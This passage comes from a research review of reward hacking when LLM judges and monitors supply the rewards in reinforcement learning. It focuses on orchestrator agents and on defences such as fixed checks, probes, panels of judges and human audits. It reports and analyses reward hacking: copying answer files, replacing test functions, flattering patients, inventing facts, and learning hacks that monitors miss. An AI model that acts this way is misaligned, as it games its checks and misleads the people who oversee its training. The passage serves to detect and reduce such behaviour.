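Each of these policies wrote a single response to a single prompt, and none managed sub-agents. The nearest evidence from agents is indirect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an edit that raised a self-improving agent's score without changing its precision in finding defects. In their survey of agents that operate apps and websites, Hu and colleagues say that keeping a judge reliable while a policy trains against it for a long time is an open challenge.

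Exploits that a judge accepts on hard prompts should get large advantages in orchestrator training too, which is a problem because orchestrators' tasks tend to be hard. If an accepted exploit is the only rewarded rollout in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5, more than on the hard mathematics problems.

Exposure would be harder to measure in orchestration traces, where a pattern can consist of several decisions that aren't suspicious individually. The orchestrator might call the checking agent, send it a brief that invites approval, and then quote the approval prominently in the report. If each of these three decisions occurs independently in 20% of rollouts, the full pattern occurs in 0.8%. With 256 rollouts per step and a judge that accepts 90% of wrong reports containing the pattern, exposure would be 1.8, close to the lowest value that led to exploitation in the main mathematics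 runs. The threshold for exploitation may be quite different for orchestrators. Finding it would take a lot of compute, because sampling 4,000 rollouts to measure frequencies takes 460 million tokens at 115,000 tokens per rollout.

Sub-agents complicate the measurement further because their text can also reach the judge. Suppose the judge overrates confident prose and one of two search agents writes that way. The orchestrator can raise its score by delegating to that agent more often, without writing confident prose itself. Freezing the sub-agents wouldn't prevent this, and a developer who searched only the orchestrator's messages for the pattern would miss it.

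An orchestrator that splits a question into parts also has some control over what kind of work the judge scores. MAPPA's coach gave regression tasks higher scores, but its agents couldn't choose their tasks. If a judge scores each action and gives coding steps a point more than searches, an orchestrator could turn a simple lookup into a program that downloads and parses a web page. Researchers could test this with CHERRL's method by adding a known bonus for one kind of sub-task and measuring whether its share of the sub-tasks grows while the final reports get no better.

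## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A developer can close some loopholes before training, watch the rollouts during it, give the judge less influence over the reward, and have people check samples of the work. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on single models, and none of the experiments below trained an orchestrator.

### Fixed checks before training

Some of the worst failures come from the software around a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes months of running a system in which one language model rewrites another's prompts and keeps the versions that score best. The tasks were reviewing contracts, checking compliance and rating code. Although the system changed prompts rather than model weights, it searched for high scores much as reinforcement learning does.

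In an early run, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the scoring program gave each missing score a default of 3 out of 5. Those 3s were closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. The same bug could distort an orchestrator's training. If an unreadable verdict earns a default reward of 0.5 and ordinary reports on a hard question earn 0.2, GRPO will reinforce reports that the judge can't process.

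Other agents could read files left from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. They copied the answers and passed all 47 contract tasks, while the same system passed 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The optimiser also identified the terms a judge checked for in explanations and had the agent include them in every answer. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise in finding defects.

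Wahi responded by making fixed rules override a language model's approval. The agents now run in isolation, with no access to old results. A program rejects any edit that makes too many changes, adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. A language model reviews the remaining edits. The system then reruns the tests and undoes any edit that lowers the pass rate.

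The test sets also contain canaries, which are tasks with a recorded answer that no honest attempt would produce. A perfect score therefore triggers an investigation. The idea came from a faulty task that only agents who had copied the answers passed, because it required them to report a full stop as a serious violation.

In about 50 rounds of editing, these measures rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two rejections occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the program allowed one. The total also slightly overstates what the measures caught, because it includes the placeholder incident, which a person caught.

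For the speed-limit question, a program could reject a report that is empty, lacks a figure, or cites a page the search agent never opened. It could also discard unreadable verdicts instead of giving them a default score. These checks take almost no compute, but they catch only the faults someone thought to write down. For example, a report that wrongly used injury figures from a page the agent had opened would pass them all.

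If the orchestrator first learns by imitating earlier runs, the developer can also remove hacked runs from the examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), this filtering kept hacking near zero when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was later trained with reinforcement learning. A penalty for detected hacks during training also allowed the true reward to recover. The paper recommends filtering where a developer can check the examples once, and the penalty otherwise. Both methods require a way to identify hacked outputs.

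### Dating the start of hacking

CHERRL, the testbed that adds a known bias to a judge, provides a reference date for the start of hacking in each run. Wang and colleagues used these dates to test a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs.

The agent receives the step number, prompt, output, rubric and total score for each logged rollout, but not the separate scores for quality and bias. It compares early outputs with late ones and proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, such as self-praise. It then writes programs to count that feature at different steps, narrows down when the feature began to spread, and reads high-scoring outputs to check the explanation. It raises an alarm only if these checks support an explanation.

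| Dataset and bias | Reference start (step) | Agent's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 82 |
| HealthBench, kind wishes | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | 5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 6 |

The errors total 120 steps, most of them from the fixed-format bias. That bias spread slowly, and its reference date ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so step 383 is a reasonable answer. General-purpose coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

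Each run had only one added bias, and all six contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent also needs some hacked outputs before it can recognise a trend. A developer who uses its estimate of when hacking began to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, should leave a margin before that step. In the run where hacking began at step 116, the agent estimated step 132, so a checkpoint from step 120 would look clean.

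Stopping training when a detector signals reward hacking can improve the final model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) did this with Llama2-7B, using its own detector. The resulting model was substantially better than one trained without early stopping, and also better than one trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, although GPT-4 judged both comparisons.

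### Monitors that act on rollouts

A monitor can also intervene while training continues. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without any prompting to do so:

| Environment | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that compiles and passes tests | The model can replace the test function |
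| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer, or half as much for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Flattering the patient |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Adding invented facts |

They monitored the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads its internal activations, and with a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which scored each output from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest outputs in a validation set. They call this a 5% false-positive rate, where a false positive is an honest output flagged as a hack, whereas a judge's false positive is a bad output that it accepts.

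Even a 5% false positive rate is high when hacks are rare. If 1% of 256 rollouts are hacks and the monitor catches 70% of them, it flags about 2 hacks and 13 honest rollouts. At 115,000 tokens per rollout, dropping the honest ones wastes about 1.5 million tokens at every training step.

Wong and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of rollouts flagged by a monitor, subtracting a penalty that grew with the monitor's score, and dropping flagged rollouts from training. In the programming environment, most runs with the fixed penalty still ended in hacking. The policies learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed, even when a monitor had been accurate before training.

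Simulated monitors were made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, they worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This fits the theory that random errors do less damage than errors with a pattern.

Under the programming rewards, whether a hack earns more than an honest attempt depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At a 20% success rate, the rate on the standard problems before training, honest attempts also earn 0.8, so honesty has no advantage. At 49%, the starting rate on the easiest set of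 problems, they earn 1.67.

Easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little. A developer could therefore include questions in training that the orchestrator already answers correctly fairly often, although it learns less from them.

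A more capable judge also helped. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often, but with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts instead of penalising them stopped the policy from changing its activations to lower a probe's score, but it brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

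Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and dropped the rollouts that a probe flagged. The last column compares the hacking rate with that of unmonitored training:

| Environment and monitor | Effect of the simple penalty | Change with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
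| Medical chat, probe | none | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | none | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | none | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the rate in an environment without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge didn't lower it. The biography probe did much worse. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Combining easier problems with dropping rollouts made this probe slightly less effective, so the combination doesn't suit every monitor.

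These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. Setting the judge's threshold also required examples from the same environment. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut an orchestrator will find would have to set the threshold using examples of other kinds of misbehaviour, and the 5% rate might not hold.

### Updating the reward as the policy changes

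A judge that has never seen the current policy's outputs is more likely to misjudge them, so developers can train it on fresh rollouts. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to operate websites and built a reward model from 12,200 rollouts, some from their own agent and some from other training methods. Programs labelled each rollout as a success or failure. The reward model takes the instruction, past actions and final page, then compares the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no".

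The reward model was about 80% accurate, compared with 70% to 73% for three judges based on GPT-4. The full method, which also generates new tasks from failed ones, raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on 165 website tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%, while imitating human demonstrations alone reached 20.6%. The benchmark's own checks measured these results, so the reward model's mistakes could not inflate them.

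Qi and colleagues describe a single training set for WebRL's reward model and no repeated retraining, although Hu and colleagues credit WebRL with updating the reward model as the policy changes. Qi and colleagues also didn't compare their reward model with one trained only on other agents' rollouts. Their results therefore support training a reward model on relevant runs, but they don't measure the benefit of updating it.

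Producing 12,200 orchestrator rollouts at 115,000 tokens each would take 1.4 billion tokens. The developer can reuse rollouts from training instead, but each still needs a label.

Retraining the reward model may also fail to stop the hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on behaviours the policy had been exploiting, but hacking still occurred. Accuracy on the reward model's test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The paper's own method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties for suspicious patterns, which it discovers and updates during training. In clinical counselling and creative writing, Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone.

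Dynalize can find a pattern only once it appears in the outputs. The search has to continue because a model blocked from exploiting one pattern can start exploiting another, as Lyu and colleagues found. The experiments also trained on one kind of task at a time, and an orchestrator that mixes searches, programs and written reports could produce many more patterns to look for.

A repaired reward may stay valid only for a limited amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. These policies performed close to the optimum in all three simulations, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for far more steps than the repair had used. The paper suggests training a new policy for about as long as the repair took.

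### Combining judges

A panel of judges can reduce false acceptances if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 95% of correct speed-limit reports and 10% of wrong ones, and a report earns the reward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 86% of correct reports and 0.1% of wrong ones.

Suppose all three judges accept the same 4% of wrong reports, perhaps those with a long table of sources, and otherwise err independently. The panel then accepts about 4% of wrong reports, and training can make the accepted ones more common.

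According to Hu and colleagues, a system called ZeroGUI greatly reduced false acceptances by asking a judge about the same screenshots several times and requiring every answer to agree. This removes random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time.

Judges from different companies are better candidates for a panel, but they can still share weaknesses. In three runs by Wong and colleagues with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of judges from three other companies fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, although the policy had never trained against them. The experiment didn't use the four judges as a panel, so it doesn't show how much a panel would help during training.

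Three judges add little compute to a rollout if they read only the final report. If each reads a full trace of 115,000 tokens, they process 345,000 tokens in total, three times as many as the rollout used.

### Requiring a verifier's pass

If a program can check part of the work, the developer can make the judge's score a bonus that only passing reports receive:

reward = check × (1 + w × judge score)

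The check is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, and w sets the size of the bonus. A persuasive report that fails the check gets no reward, so the judge's errors affect only the choice among reports that pass.

When all eight reports in a group pass, however, standard GRPO cancels the judge's weight w because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It would cancel the weight on K2.5's bonus for creating sub-agents in the same way. This happens in 0.4% of groups if the orchestrator passes half the time, but in 43% if it passes 90% of the time. The judge's influence therefore grows as the orchestrator improves, unless the developer leaves out the division.

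This protection covers only errors that the check can detect. A program that confirms that each figure appears on its cited page will still pass injury figures labelled as deaths. The bonus also doesn't help when every report in a group fails the check.

In Wahi's records, six edits that the reviewing model had approved failed the later tests, which is the closest measurement of the check's benefit. In one run, diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing edits took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. An orchestrator's developer already runs the rollouts during training, so only the check itself would add compute.

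### Using scores to allocate rollouts

A developer can also keep the judge's scores out of the reward and use them only to decide where to spend more computation. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PATR.

PATR starts four attempts at each software repair task and scores the unfinished ones every 13 interactions. It splits each of the most promising attempts into two different continuations, lets average ones continue, and stops any that score more than 0.5 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1. It also stops an agent that repeats the same action six times. GRPO then trains on the whole group with the usual outcome rewards.

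On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, ordinary GRPO solved 22.2% of tasks. PATR solved 27.2% with a process reward model as the scorer and 26.0% with a language-model judge. Branching at random solved 24.8%, so about half of the best version's gain came from branching itself. The remaining 2.4 points amount to 12 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

Keeping scores out of the reward limits the damage from a biased scorer. If the scorer favours long, confident briefs that succeed no more often than short ones, PATR wastes rollouts on continuing from those briefs, but the outcome rewards give them no advantage on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PATR's process reward model may favour actions with longer responses.

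The separation is incomplete because a stopped attempt stays in the group as a negative example even if it would have succeeded, so the scorer can still cause training to penalise good work. Leaving these attempts out lowered the results to 25.8% with the reward model and 23.4% with the judge, which suggests that most of them were rightly counted as failures. The wide margin below the median probably helps avoid stopping good attempts. An orchestrator that starts slowly because it is gathering sources carefully could look unpromising, and a developer might prefer to let such runs finish.

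### Human labels for stopping and rolling back

All these defences need an outside measure of whether the work is improving, which a small set of human labels can provide. People label fresh outputs at regular intervals, using the same blind procedure as in the test before training. The developer never uses these labels to train the judge, adjust its prompt or reward the policy.

The labels must stay hidden because tuning a judge on them makes it look better than it is. Wahi tuned a judge until its ratings exactly matched human ratings for 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. Most of the additional reference ratings came from a model calibrated to human ratings, which may explain part of the drop.

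Suppose people label 200 new speed-limit reports after every 100 steps of training:

| Step | Reports the judge accepts | Reports people rate as right | Wrong reports the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 (27%) | 40 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| 100 | 74 (37%) | 60 (30%) | 17 of 140 (12%) |
| 200 | 98 (49%) | 68 (34%) | 33 of 132 (25%) |
| 300 | 130 (65%) | 52 (26%) | 81 of 148 (55%) |

From step 200 to step 300, the judge's acceptance rate rises by 16 points while human-rated success falls by 8. Because the samples are small, the 95% range for the change in success runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 1, so the fall alone isn't conclusive. The judge's false-positive rate is an earlier and clearer warning sign. It doubles between steps 100 and 200, while success still seems to be improving, and this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the training reward nor a judge's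 memory of its own past scores would reveal the increase.

The developer should pause training at step 200. If the 33 wrong reports that the judge accepted share a pattern, the safest course is to correct the judge and resume from step 100. The step 200 checkpoint may still be the best one to use, since it has the highest success rate, but its 4-point lead over step 100 is within the margin of error. The developer should confirm the choice on a new sample, because picking the highest of several measurements favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

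If checking a report takes 15 minutes, each audit of 200 takes 50 hours. A smaller audit of 50 reports, all accepted by the judge, would take 12.5 hours. In this example, the share of accepted reports that are right goes from 70% to 77%, then to 66% and 38%. With 50 reports, the drop to 66% could easily be chance, so the smaller audit probably wouldn't show a clear decline until step 300. It would also miss any good reports that the judge had started to reject.

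The labels themselves need checking. In one of Wahi's systems, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels and marked a contract clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the faulty labels. A second person would catch this kind of error with little effort by comparing a few labels with the original comments before each audit.
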